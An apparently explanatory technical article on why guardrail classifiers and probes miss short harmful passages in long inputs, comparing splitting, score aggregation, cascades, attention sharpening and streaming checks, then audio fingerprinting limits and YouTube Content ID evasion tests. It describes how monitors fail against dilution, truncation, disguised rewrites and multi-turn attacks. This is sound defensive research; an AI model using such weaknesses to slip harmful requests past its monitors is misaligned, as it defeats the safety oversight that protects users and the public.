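Random guessing would get about 27%. Splitting worked best for both models, which could not make much use of a longer input. But it was slower, taking 226 milliseconds for eleven windows on a shared graphics processor, compared with 117 milliseconds for one pass with the higher limit.

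Raising the input limit helped more when the model had been trained on long documents. In a related test, going from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the released model's accuracy from 33.1% to 39.2%, but it improved a model trained on long documents from 48.8% to 70.5%. Khan and T did not try splitting with that model, so it's unclear whether splitting or the higher limit would have worked better.

The gain from long-document training also depended on the filler. Compared with training only on short texts, long-document training raised accuracy by 19.2 points when the filler was office text like that in the training data, and by 13.2 points when it was encyclopaedic. When the filler came from the model's other tasks, accuracy fell by 2.0 points, which could be chance. Long-document training may therefore help less in moderation, where the harmless parts of a real document often resemble the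 material a classifier has learned to judge.

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) reports a case in which splitting documents did worse than feeding them in whole. The task was to find relevant passages in company reports longer than the encoder's 8,192-token training length. Whole documents scored 43.1 and overlapping windows scored 25.4. Search is different from moderation, but the result shows that splitting isn't always the safer choice when a text is longer than those in the training data.

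A hierarchical model combines the two approaches. It turns each window into a numerical representation and passes these to a further layer, which makes one decision about the document. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* cites a version that uses BERT on segments of 200 tokens. The further layer can learn that two windows matter together, which the any-window rule can't do. But it needs training on whole documents and can only combine details that are kept in each window's representation.

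### Summarising first

A developer can also have a language model summarise a long text and then classify the summary. The summary can bring distant passages together and keep the context that explains a quotation. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) notes that shortening a document can remove noise and make it more useful for search.

For moderation, the obvious risk is that the summary omits the harmful part. A good summary of a 3,000-token report could reasonably leave out one unrelated 100-token paragraph. It could also replace a specific threat with a mild description, such as "the writer expresses anger". The HaloGuard report rejects summarising in stages because the added component could drop details that matter for safety, but it gives no measurements for this either.

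Asking the summariser to list anything potentially harmful would reduce the risk, but the summariser would then be acting as a content classifier on the long text. Like a guardrail model, it could miss a harmful passage because of the passage's position or because the surrounding text dilutes it. A developer could test this by inserting known harmful passages and counting how many appear in the summaries.

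### Checking again later

The HaloGuard report recommends splitting mainly for a slower check that runs in the background. A fast classifier reads a limited part of the input before the chatbot answers, and the slower check afterwards covers the whole input with a sliding window. The slower check can use more overlap between windows or a larger model without delaying the user.

A later check still lets a company remove an uploaded document, suspend an account or add a missed example to its training data, but it can't take back instructions that a chatbot has already given. For requests where that matters, the application has to wait for the full check or refuse to process the unchecked part.

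A second check can also review what the first one flags. In the earlier example, windows flagged 4,490 of 9,900 harmless documents. If a larger model then read each flagged window with the surrounding pages and cleared 90% of these false alarms, about 450 would remain for human reviewers. The surrounding pages could help it recognise a quotation or a training manual. But a review limited to flagged documents can't catch the 15 harmful ones that the windows missed, so the company would also need to run the slower check on at least a sample of the documents that passed.

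## Can a classifier be built so that a small harmful part still counts?

A developer can split a text and apply the any-window rule without changing the classifier. A developer who can change the classifier could also alter, for example, how it combines token scores, its training data, or how its attention heads distribute their attention. In one test, the best of these designs caught nearly all harmful requests in prompts of close to a million tokens and raised few false alarms. They did much worse against people who deliberately disguise their requests.

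### Four ways to combine token scores

Many probes give each token a score v, which is high if the token looks harmful, and then combine the n scores into one. These are four common rules:

- mean = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n
- attention-weighted mean = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)
- maximum = the largest of v₁, v₂, …, vₙ
- maximum of rolling means = the largest mean of any w consecutive scores

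Here a is a positive weight the probe learns for each token, and w is the length of a short window that moves through the text one token at a time.

Suppose a text contains 100 consecutive harmful tokens that score +4 each, and every harmless token scores −1. The probe flags any text with a combined score above 0. The attention-weighted probe gives each harmful token ten times the weight of a harmless one, and the rolling window covers ten tokens. The last column shows a harmless text in which the probe wrongly gives one token a score of +4 and the higher weight.

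| Rule | 500 tokens, 100 harmful | 10,000 tokens, 100 harmful | 10,000 tokens, one misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 2.57 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |

Both the mean and the attention-weighted mean fail to flag the longer text. For the attention-weighted score to reach zero, each harmful token would need about 25 times the weight of a harmless one in a 10,000-token text, and about 2,250 times in a 900,000-token text.

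Using the maximum token score avoids dilution completely, but it flags a text if any single token crosses the threshold, so a false alarm becomes more likely as the text gets longer, just as it does with windows. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 10,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

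A rolling mean catches a short harmful passage without being triggered by a single misjudged token. In this example, three harmful tokens out of ten are enough. But it can miss harmful content that is thinly spread. If every tenth token were harmful, no window would score above −0.5, although the text would contain far more harmful tokens than the text with a single harmful passage.

### A test on very long prompts

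Kramár and colleagues compared these rules in probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short prompts and conversations. They made the long test prompts by combining short requests with code from public repositories, and placed each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

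| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted mean, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

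A test on short prompts would have shown little difference between these probes. The attention probe trained on short prompts flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks. The paper's text describes the opposite problem, in which attention weighting causes too many long inputs to be flagged.

If 100 of 10,000 long prompts were attacks, the selected probe would catch 97 of them and flag about 120 harmless prompts. The maximum-based probe with 20 heads would catch all 100 but flag more than 8,000 harmless prompts. This probe adds up each head's highest score, so extra heads give a long text more chances to reach a high total. A similar probe with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts and missed 0.4% of the attacks.

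An exponential moving average updates a running score with each new token. In this probe, the new token counts for half of the updated score, so one misjudged token in the example above would raise it from −1 to +1.5, enough to flag the text. A ten-token rolling mean would rise only to −0.5. The moving average's heavy weight on the latest token probably explains many of the extra false alarms.

The selected probe adds attention weighting inside each ten-token window, which weakens the window's protection against a single misjudged token. If the misjudged token also gets ten times the weight of each of its neighbours, the window's score is (40 − 9) / 19 = 1.6, and the probe flags the text. The rule works well only if the probe rarely gives a harmless token both a high score and a high weight.

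All these results depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When they used a weight of fifty instead of ten, the selected probe flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts but missed 10.0% of long attacks.

A separate threshold for long prompts could help some probes, but it would do little for probes that use the mean. In a 900,000-token version of the example, the mean is −0.9994 with the harmful passage and −1 without it. Ordinary differences between harmless texts would hide such a small gap.

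The long-attack results come from only 436 prompts. Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 but discarded 1,711 because the requests in them also appeared in the training data. The selected probe's 3.0% miss rate is at most about 13 attacks. They also chose this probe after seeing the test results, so its figures may be slightly too good.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, searched about 2,500 other probe designs. It started from an attention probe and arrived at maximum-based designs by itself. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The training data contained no long prompts, but AlphaEvolve's scoring included some, so the result doesn't show that short texts are enough to find a good design.

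### Training on long prompts

Attention weighting can work on long prompts if the probe is trained on them, as the last row of the table shows. The probe in that row had an overall weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, which was trained only on short prompts. Since the same kind of probe could learn to separate a short request from a million tokens of code, the original attention probe failed because of what it had learned in training.

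However, training this way cost 22 times as much. A probe learns from the internal activations for every token, and the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train it. Kramár and colleagues had to build a system to move the data in and out during training.

A company that trains one small probe might accept that drawback. It matters more when developers want to compare many designs, as AlphaEvolve did, or train each design many times. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design in their main comparison 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best result. Choosing a better design reduced error about 13 times as much as choosing a better starting point.

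Training on long prompts is also unnecessary if a probe will only be used on short ones. On nine ordinary classification tasks, where the test texts resembled the training texts, attention-weighted probes did about as well as any other design. Rolling means did better when the test prompts were much longer than the training prompts.

### Handing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade combines a classifier that uses little compute with a larger one that uses more. The first classifier allows inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and leaves the rest for the larger one to decide.

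Kramár and colleagues used the selected probe as the cheap classifier and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

A cascade can't catch an attack that the first classifier confidently scores as harmless. In the worked example, the mean gives a score of −0.95 to the 10,000-token text with a harmful passage and −1 to a harmless text. If the larger model only receives texts that score between −0.5 and 0.5, neither text reaches it. The first classifier therefore has to keep harmless text from diluting the score of a harmful passage.

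The larger model's accuracy on long prompts also matters. Used alone on long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.4% and the smaller Flash-Lite 55.4%, while the selected probe missed 3.0%. Flash and Pro flagged fewer harmless long prompts than the probe, so on very long prompts they may be more useful for clearing false alarms than for finding missed attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. A probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, its threshold can be low enough to catch many doubtful cases.

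In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as an earlier design that ran a larger classifier on everything.

Cunningham and colleagues also use a rolling mean, but during training. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token has little effect, and give the positions with the highest averages the most influence on what the probe learns. The weighting addresses a problem with the training labels, which apply to a whole exchange rather than to individual tokens.

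Suppose two replies share the same harmless first paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every position counted equally, the probe would learn to score that paragraph as half harmful. Giving most of the influence to positions that already look harmful lets the probe score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the instructions begin. Using both changes worked better than using either alone.

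These comparisons of probe designs used stored exchanges truncated to at most 20,000 tokens. They show that smoothing and weighting help at ordinary lengths, but they don't show whether the probe would work on the 900,000-token prompts on which the mean and attention probes failed.

### Attacks that adapt to the classifier

Better aggregation did not solve the problem of disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests to hide their purpose and used an automated check to confirm that the answers would still be harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, compared with 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

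The rewritten requests were short, so dilution by long filler can't explain these misses. The selected probe also missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. One maximum-based probe missed only 3.9% of the rewritten requests, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

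Cunningham and colleagues report a stronger result for their full system. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. This is compatible with the Gemini result, because Cunningham and colleagues counted successful methods per attempt, while the Gemini researchers counted missed prompts. The Anthropic tests were also limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a different subject from the Gemini tests.

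### Comparing long prompts with long examples

Unlike these probes, kNNGuard compares a prompt with stored examples, using both a language model's internal state and a text encoder. Ronchetti gives three causes for its failures on long prompts:

- The stored examples are short, and a language model's internal state changes with the length of the text.
- The text encoder reads only the first 256 tokens.
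- The language model has to represent the whole prompt in its state at the final token, which dilutes a harmful passage.

The audit's measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives averages for two language models on harmful and harmless prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

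| Version of kNNGuard | Language model's state | Text encoder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stored examples | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Separate short and long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Encoder that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The first change was to keep one set of examples for prompts of up to 256 tokens and another for longer prompts. This adds no delay, because the system only has to count the tokens and pick a set. Ronchetti also tried mixing short and long examples in one set, but that worsened results on short prompts.

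Ronchetti measured this mismatch on kNNGuard's other task, checking answers against a source passage. The test compared the average state for the short acceptable examples with the average for acceptable test prompts, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. In one model, the similarity was 0.84 for short test prompts and 0.26 for long ones. A long acceptable prompt can therefore look unlike every stored example, whatever its subject.

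Window pooling reads the language model's state at every 256th token, scores each state against the examples, and averages the two highest scores. This average is less sensitive to a single outlier than the maximum is. The AUROC was 0.828 with the average and 0.815 with the maximum, but the difference is too small to show which is better.

This takes less compute than splitting the text and running the model on each window, because the model reads the prompt only once. But each state depends on all the text up to that point, so a passage near the end can still be diluted by everything before it. Ronchetti did split the prompt into separate windows for the text encoder, which gives only one result per text.

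One limitation of the test is that the harmful subject ran through the whole prompt, so the encoder lost little by reading only 256 tokens. Removing the truncation lowered its AUROC from 0.894 to 0.847, and the best combined result came from a version that still truncated the text. Ronchetti attributes the drop to compressing thousands of tokens into a single representation, whereas truncation kept the prompts and stored examples the same length.

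A developer who relied on this benchmark could conclude that a classifier can safely ignore everything after the first 256 tokens. The benchmark can't measure the harm from truncation unless some prompts are harmful only after that point. It is also weak evidence that window pooling helps a classifier detect a small harmful passage, because few of these prompts seem to have been harmful only in one small passage.

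Window pooling worsened performance on the answer-checking task, lowering the AUROC for the language model's state from 0.607 to 0.562 on long inputs. The answer comes at the end, so the earlier states that the method reads contain no information about it. A method that helps with one task can therefore add noise to another. Before using any of these versions, a company would also need to measure how many false alarms it raises at a particular threshold, because AUROC doesn't show this.

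### Sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce dilution inside guardrail models by changing how much weight some attention heads give to their highest-scoring tokens. They divided each attention score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens get a larger share of the attention.

In the earlier softmax example, a 32,000-token text contained 100 harmful tokens, each with ten times the weight of a harmless token, and together they received 3% of the attention. Halving the temperature squares the weights, so the weight of each harmful token rises from 10 to 100, while the weight of each harmless token stays at 1. The harmful tokens' share of the attention becomes 10,000 / (10,000 + 31,900) = 24%.

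Sharpening favours whatever already scores highest, harmful or not. The last column of this table gives one harmless token an initial weight of 100.

| Temperature | Weight of each harmful token | Attention on the passage | Attention on the passage with one distracting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 24% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 2,154 | 87% | 4% |

Without the distraction, a temperature of 0.3 restores the harmful passage's share of attention to the 87% it had in a 256-token text, but the same temperature gives almost all the attention to one harmless token when the distraction is present. This is a reason to sharpen only heads that reliably pick out harmful passages, and not to sharpen them too much.

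Chen and colleagues chose the heads by comparing how much attention each one gave to a harmful token and to a filler token. They ranked the heads at eight text lengths and kept those that ranked highest overall. They needed texts with the harmful part marked to find the heads, but not to use the method afterwards.

For texts of 32,768 words, halving the temperature in the top 10% of attention heads raised average F1 across six models from 40.2% to 56.2%. Lowering it to 0.1 in the same heads gave 48.6%, which is consistent with the risk that too much sharpening hurts performance. Flagging every text would score 73%, so sharpening alone did not make these models reliable at that length. Splitting the texts raised the score to 78.1%.

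A routed version adjusted the heads and temperature to each text, much as routed splitting adjusts the window size. Across all lengths, it raised F1 from 64.9% to 76.4% and the false positive rate from 16.9% to 21.9%. Routed splitting had a higher F1 (82.0%) but also a higher false positive rate (29.4%).

Sharpening lowered the false positive rate on both sets of long chatbot replies, from 26.3% to 20.4% on one and from 24.9% to 15.8% on the other. The drop is probably due to fewer unreadable verdicts, as with splitting.

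Sharpening raised the main score by an average of 12.6 points across five test sets, and splitting raised it by 21.8. Sharpening added only 1.3 points for PolyGuard and 1.6 for Qwen3Guard, which already did fairly well, but 28.1 for NemotronGuard V2. Sharpening processed about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single ordinary run, while splitting processed nearly three times as many for the longest texts.

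Splitting works with almost any classifier, but sharpening requires access to the model's attention scores, so a developer can't add it to a moderation service that returns only a result. A developer who runs an open model may still prefer sharpening if they want fewer false alarms or lower costs.

### Scoring text as the chatbot writes it

A streaming classifier checks a chatbot's reply while the chatbot is still producing it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for testing such classifiers, which counts a reply as unsafe if the classifier flags it at any point. This rule doesn't average over the whole reply, so it might avoid dilution.

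*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels every token of a reply. To reduce brief false alarms, it flags a reply only after two consecutive tokens get an "unsafe" or "controversial" label. On ordinary benchmarks, this version scored about two points lower than the one that judges only complete replies.

The streaming version also lost recall on long texts. In the test by Chen and colleagues, its recall under the strict setting fell from 84.6% at 256 words to 18.4% at 32,768, while the ordinary version's fell from 87.9% to 33.5%. The streaming version's false positive rate also fell, from 21.5% to 4.8%, so its scores seem to have moved towards "safe", as other guardrail models' scores did.

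Dilution can occur before the classifier combines its token scores. The classifier labels each token from an internal state that depends on attention to the earlier text. If 30,000 harmless words come before a harmful passage, they can take attention from it and lower its tokens' scores. Neither an any-token rule nor a two-token rule can flag a passage if every token in it already scores as safe.

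Another reason is that Qwen3Guard's streaming version learns to classify a prompt from the model's state at the final token, since the whole prompt is available before the reply starts. About two-thirds of the harmful test samples were prompts, so the any-point rule for replies could not have helped with most of them. Separate results for prompts and replies would show how much of the loss comes from this design.

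When a classifier with causal attention scores a streamed reply, later text can't change the scores of earlier tokens. The classifier should therefore flag a harmful passage at the start as easily as it would in a short reply, however much harmless text follows. A passage at the end may be harder to flag, because all the text before it can affect its scores.

The same is true of an attention-weighted probe that keeps a running score. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update the score after each token without going back over the text:

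new score = old score + b × (v − old score)

Here v is the new token's score and b is its weight divided by the total weight so far. Suppose 9,900 harmless tokens, each scoring −1, come before the 100 harmful tokens in the worked example. The first harmful token has b = 10 / 9,910, or about 0.1%, and raises the running score only to −0.995. After all 100, the score is −0.54, still below the threshold. If the harmful tokens come first, the running score starts at +4 and the probe flags the text immediately.

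A maximum of rolling means avoids this problem as long as the token scores stay accurate. It also suits streaming because the probe only needs to store the highest window score so far and the last few tokens. But Kramár and colleagues tested it on prompts and did not measure when it would flag a reply in progress.

Streaming classifiers are popular partly because they process each token only once, which saves compute. One way to monitor a reply with an ordinary guardrail model is to send the model all the text so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 3,200-token reply, that takes 100 checks and processes 161,600 tokens in total, about 50 times the length of the reply.

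Judging incomplete text causes its own errors, because a sentence that starts by describing a weapon may end with a warning or with instructions for building it. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning and lead to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, so it checks completed sentences instead. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes needless refusals and missed attacks to the lack of later text.

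*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a reply are. It missed fewer unsafe replies and intervened on time more often than a classifier trained to detect the point where a reply becomes unsafe. The method deals with text the chatbot has not written yet, which is a different problem from dilution by text it has already written. Solving the dilution problem would require training or testing on long replies.

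The way developers label training data shows how hard that point is to find. For Qwen3Guard, they cut each unsafe reply after every token and had several language models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part only if at least 85% of the continuations were judged unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far unsafe. About 86% of the time in tests, the classifier's first flag fell in the sentence that human reviewers had marked. When the text also included a model's reasoning before its answer, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

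Checking the reply can also reveal harm that was hard to see in the prompt. A harmful request may be split into harmless-looking pieces across a long prompt, but the chatbot has to combine them to answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate checks of the prompt and reply with one classifier that reads the prompt together with the reply as it is written.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic then added the cascade. The new classifier can connect pieces that separate checks of the prompt and reply would miss, but only if both fit within its input limit and the added text doesn't make the evidence harder to detect.

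## How do audio and video fingerprints find a short match inside a long recording?

A fingerprinting system can find ten seconds of a known song in a two-hour recording, about 0.1% of the total. It searches for copies of catalogued material, so it can count matching details and ignore the rest of the recording. It can still miss the excerpt if its database holds only part of the song, if it examines only part of the recording, or if it requires a match longer than ten seconds.

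### Turning sound into a fingerprint

*An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) explains the method behind Shazam, which identifies songs from a few seconds recorded on a phone. The method starts from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment.

1. Find the peaks, which are points in the spectrogram with more energy than everything around them. Keep each peak's time and frequency, and discard its loudness.
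2. Pair each peak with several others nearby. Each pair gives a hash made of three numbers: the two frequencies and the time between the peaks.
3. Store each hash with the name of the track and the time at which the pair occurs in it.
4. Compute hashes for the unknown recording in the same way, and look up each one in the database.
5. For every matching hash, subtract its time in the recording from its time in the track. The score is the largest number of hashes that share the same difference.

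Pairing peaks makes the search much faster. If a frequency takes 10 bits to store, a single peak can have only 1,024 values, so it matches many places in the database. A pair takes 30 bits and has about a billion possible values. Wang estimates that pairing each peak with ten others makes the search about 10,000 times faster and takes about ten times the storage.

A pair survives noise only if both of its peaks do, so if half of the peaks survive, a quarter of the pairs will. But each peak belongs to ten pairs, so the chance that it survives along with at least one partner is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or almost 50%. The extra pairs therefore make up for most of the loss from requiring both peaks to survive.

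### A clip from the middle of a song

Suppose a ten-minute video contains ten seconds of a song, from 90 to 100 seconds into the track, and the clip starts 400 seconds into the video. Six of the video's hashes match hashes stored for that song:

| Hash | Time in the song | Time in the video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.2 s | 401.2 s | −310.0 s |
| B | 93.5 s | 403.5 s | −310.0 s |
| C | 94.1 s | 404.1 s | −310.0 s |
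| D | 96.8 s | 406.8 s | −310.0 s |
| E | 130.4 s | 52.0 s | 78.4 s |
| F | 17.9 s | 221.7 s | −203.8 s |

The first four hashes have the same difference, so the song's score is 4. E and F are coincidences, and neither shares its difference with any other hash. A real match would have many more hashes, but the calculation is the same.

The clip's position doesn't matter because each hash contains the time between two peaks, not the time since the start of the file. The score is a count of matches, so the other 590 seconds of the video don't lower it. An average over the whole video would be diluted, as the mean of a probe's token scores is.

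A longer video produces more chance matches. Wang sets the threshold by collecting the scores of tracks that don't match, allowing for the size of the database, and choosing an acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. A threshold set on 15-second phone recordings could be too low for a two-hour upload, just as a threshold set on short texts is too low for long ones.

### Three limits

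The song in the example matches only because the database covers its 90th to 100th seconds and the system examines the video beyond 400 seconds. Any one of these settings would make the system miss it:

| Limit | Example setting | Why the system misses the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the song in the database | First 30 seconds | The database has no hashes from 90 to 100 seconds |
| Part of the video that the system examines | First 5 minutes | The clip starts after 6 minutes 40 seconds |
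| Shortest match that counts | 20 seconds | The clip lasts 10 seconds |

The first two settings work like truncation, one of the database and the other of the upload, so lowering the threshold can't fix either.

Storing fingerprints for only part of each song and examining only part of each upload both save money. At a hypothetical rate of 50 hashes a second and Wang's 8 bytes per hash, a three-minute song takes 72,000 bytes, while its first 30 seconds take 12,000. For a million songs, that is 72 gigabytes versus 12. Examining the whole upload need not cost much, since Wang reports a search speed of over 1,000 times real time for copyright monitoring. At that speed, a two-hour recording takes about seven seconds.

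Some services may nevertheless check only the start of a file. Pex's *More than 1M modified audio tracks are on DSPs* says some recognition services may miss a song unless a nearly unmodified copy appears in the first part of the file. Pex sells a competing service, so this is weak evidence.

The third limit depends on noise as well as on policy. Suppose the system needs 15 hashes with the same time difference and a song produces 50 hashes a second. The system then needs 0.6 seconds of music if half of the hashes survive, and 15 seconds if only 2% do. This is close to Wang's finding that a heavily corrupted 15-second sample could give a significant match when only 1–2% of its hashes survived.

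### Scott Smitelli's test of YouTube

In 2009, YouTube user Scott Smitelli tried to find the limits of the site's audio matching by uploading 82 videos with altered versions of one song, "I Know What Boys Like" by the Waitresses. EFF, an American digital-rights group, quoted Smitelli's conclusions at length.

YouTube's system missed an upload in which Smitelli had muted only the first 30 seconds of the song, but caught another in which Smitelli had muted everything after that point. Smitelli inferred that the database held data only from the first 30 seconds of the song, and added that other songs might be different.

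Techdirt's *An Analysis Of YouTube's Content Fingerprinting System* (2009) drew another conclusion from the same trials, that the system seemed to look only at the beginning of a video. These are different limits, but muting doesn't move the song, so the first 30 seconds of the song were also the first 30 seconds of the upload. Both explanations predict both of Smitelli's results:

| Upload | If the database holds only the song's first 30 seconds | If the system examines only the upload's first 30 seconds |
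|---|---|---|
| Song with its first 30 seconds muted | Miss | Miss |
| Song muted after 30 seconds | Match | Match |
| Whole song, starting one minute into the recording | Match | Miss |

The third row shows how an engineer could tell the two faults apart when testing a system before release. The song in the test has to start at a different time in the recording than in the reference.

Boing Boing's *HOWTO sneak Hitler onto YouTube* (2010) offered a third interpretation, that using less than 30 seconds of the song seemed to avoid a match. A minimum length alone can't explain the two muting trials, because the part the system missed was presumably much longer than the 30 seconds it matched.

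The reference could also have been a different edit of the song that began the same way and then diverged. Wang's method is so sensitive to the exact recording that it can distinguish performances that sound almost identical. Smitelli later wrote in *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, citing a YouTube employee, that YouTube's audio matching came from another company, Audible Magic. Audible Magic's method may have been less strict than Wang's, so it's unclear how likely this explanation is.

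Other reports from the time suggest that YouTube didn't always check only beginnings. A reader told Techdirt that the system had flagged a video with 20 seconds of an AC/DC song at the end. Coding Horror's *YouTube vs. Fair Use* describes how YouTube matched a 90-second clip from the middle of a film within an hour. Neither report is enough to establish what happened in Smitelli's trials, because the first is an unverified comment and the match in the second may have come from YouTube's separate system for matching pictures.

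The 82 uploads provide a lot of evidence about one song but little about the rest of the database. Even if Smitelli had picked the song at random and its reference really was incomplete, the result would be consistent with only one reference in 20 being incomplete, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the two muting trials with 50 songs would have revealed much more than altering the same song further. About a year and a half later, Smitelli also warned that some of the findings might have changed.

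### What YouTube documents now

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with fingerprints made from reference files that copyright owners supply. YouTube's *Best practices for references* recommends full-length files over clips because they make matching more effective. Content ID can also claim an upload that matches only part of a reference, according to YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID*.

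According to YouTube's *Exclude parts of your references*, owners must exclude from their references any segment they don't have the rights to, such as someone else's footage in a television programme. An upload that copies only that segment should not produce a claim from that reference, so a missed clip can be correct behaviour. A tester outside YouTube can't tell when a clip was missed for this reason.

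Owners can also set rules for which matches lead to a claim, based on the match's length, its share of the upload or its share of the reference. Suppose an hour-long video uses 30 seconds of a three-minute song. The match covers 17% of the song, which is the reference, but only 0.8% of the video. Content ID would find the match under any of these rules, but a 10% minimum would allow a claim only if it applied to the share of the reference rather than the share of the upload.

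Exclusions can affect these percentages because YouTube says excluded parts can still count towards the length of the reference. If an owner excludes 20 minutes of a 60-minute programme, an upload of the remaining 40 minutes may count as only 67% of the reference. A rule requiring 70% would then never produce a claim.

*Best practices for references* gives no minimum match length. Companies that distribute music to YouTube publish figures, but these may describe what the companies accept instead of what Content ID can find. La Cupula Music says that Content ID neither accepts nor claims audio shorter than 20 seconds. In *Are My Tracks Eligible for YouTube's Content ID?*, iMusician requires tracks to be longer than 30 seconds. The iMusician rule applies to the length of the reference, so a three-minute track could still match a ten-second clip.

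The absence of a claim doesn't show that the fingerprint failed, either. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos and found that Content ID failed to flag 45% of those it should have flagged. They attribute the errors mainly to YouTube's rules about who can use the system, not to the matching technology. If a song's owner hasn't supplied a reference, Content ID can't match even a long clip of it.

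### How many seconds a match needs

Researchers can measure short matches more directly because they control the database. Wang took clips from the middle of songs in a database of 10,000 tracks and added noise recorded in a pub. The system recognised half of the 15-second clips when the noise had about eight times the power of the music, half of the 10-second clips at about four times, and half of the 5-second clips at about twice. When Wang also compressed the sound as a mobile phone would, the music needed about two and a half times the power of the noise for the system to recognise half of the 5-second clips.

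Newer systems need less time if the audio is clean. *Turning music identification into a neural forward pass* (2026) tested clips taken from random points in 1,000 tracks. Dejavu and GraFPrint search a database of fingerprints, while the "direct recognition" system is a neural network that names the track directly.

| System | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
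| Dejavu | 76.3% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| GraFPrint | 86.6% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| Direct recognition | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

GraFPrint was better than Dejavu at one second and worse from two seconds on, so their ranking depends on the length tested. Direct recognition hardly depended on length, which suggests that one second of clean music contains enough information to identify the track among 1,000.

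Every clip in this test came from one of the 1,000 tracks, so a system could always give its best guess. Most of the audio an upload filter checks matches nothing in its database, and the filter has to recognise that too. The accuracy figures don't show how many false claims each system would make on one-second clips.

Noise makes short clips considerably harder to find. *Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Effective Audio Fingerprinting* (2025) counted a match as correct only if the system also located the clip to within half a second. With noise as powerful as the music, the tested models found about 44% to 58.5% of two-second clips. With five-second clips and about a third as much noise, the best model found 90.2%. In a harder test meant to resemble real use, NAFP, an established neural system, found only 4.3% of one-second clips at the highest level of distortion, although it had scored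 over 90% under the usual test conditions.

Changing the playback speed also reduces accuracy more for short clips than for long ones. *PeakNetFP* (2025) cites results for an older method, QuadFP, on music played at between 70% and 130% of its normal speed. QuadFP identified 92.9% of 10-second clips and 28.1% of 2.5-second clips.

*Variable-Length Audio Fingerprinting* (2026) uses segments that vary from 0.5 to 5 seconds, instead of a fixed one second, to improve short matches. The researchers searched for distorted clips of 500 tracks in a database that also held 10,000 unrelated ones. The largest advantage over earlier systems, about 5%, came with one-second clips.

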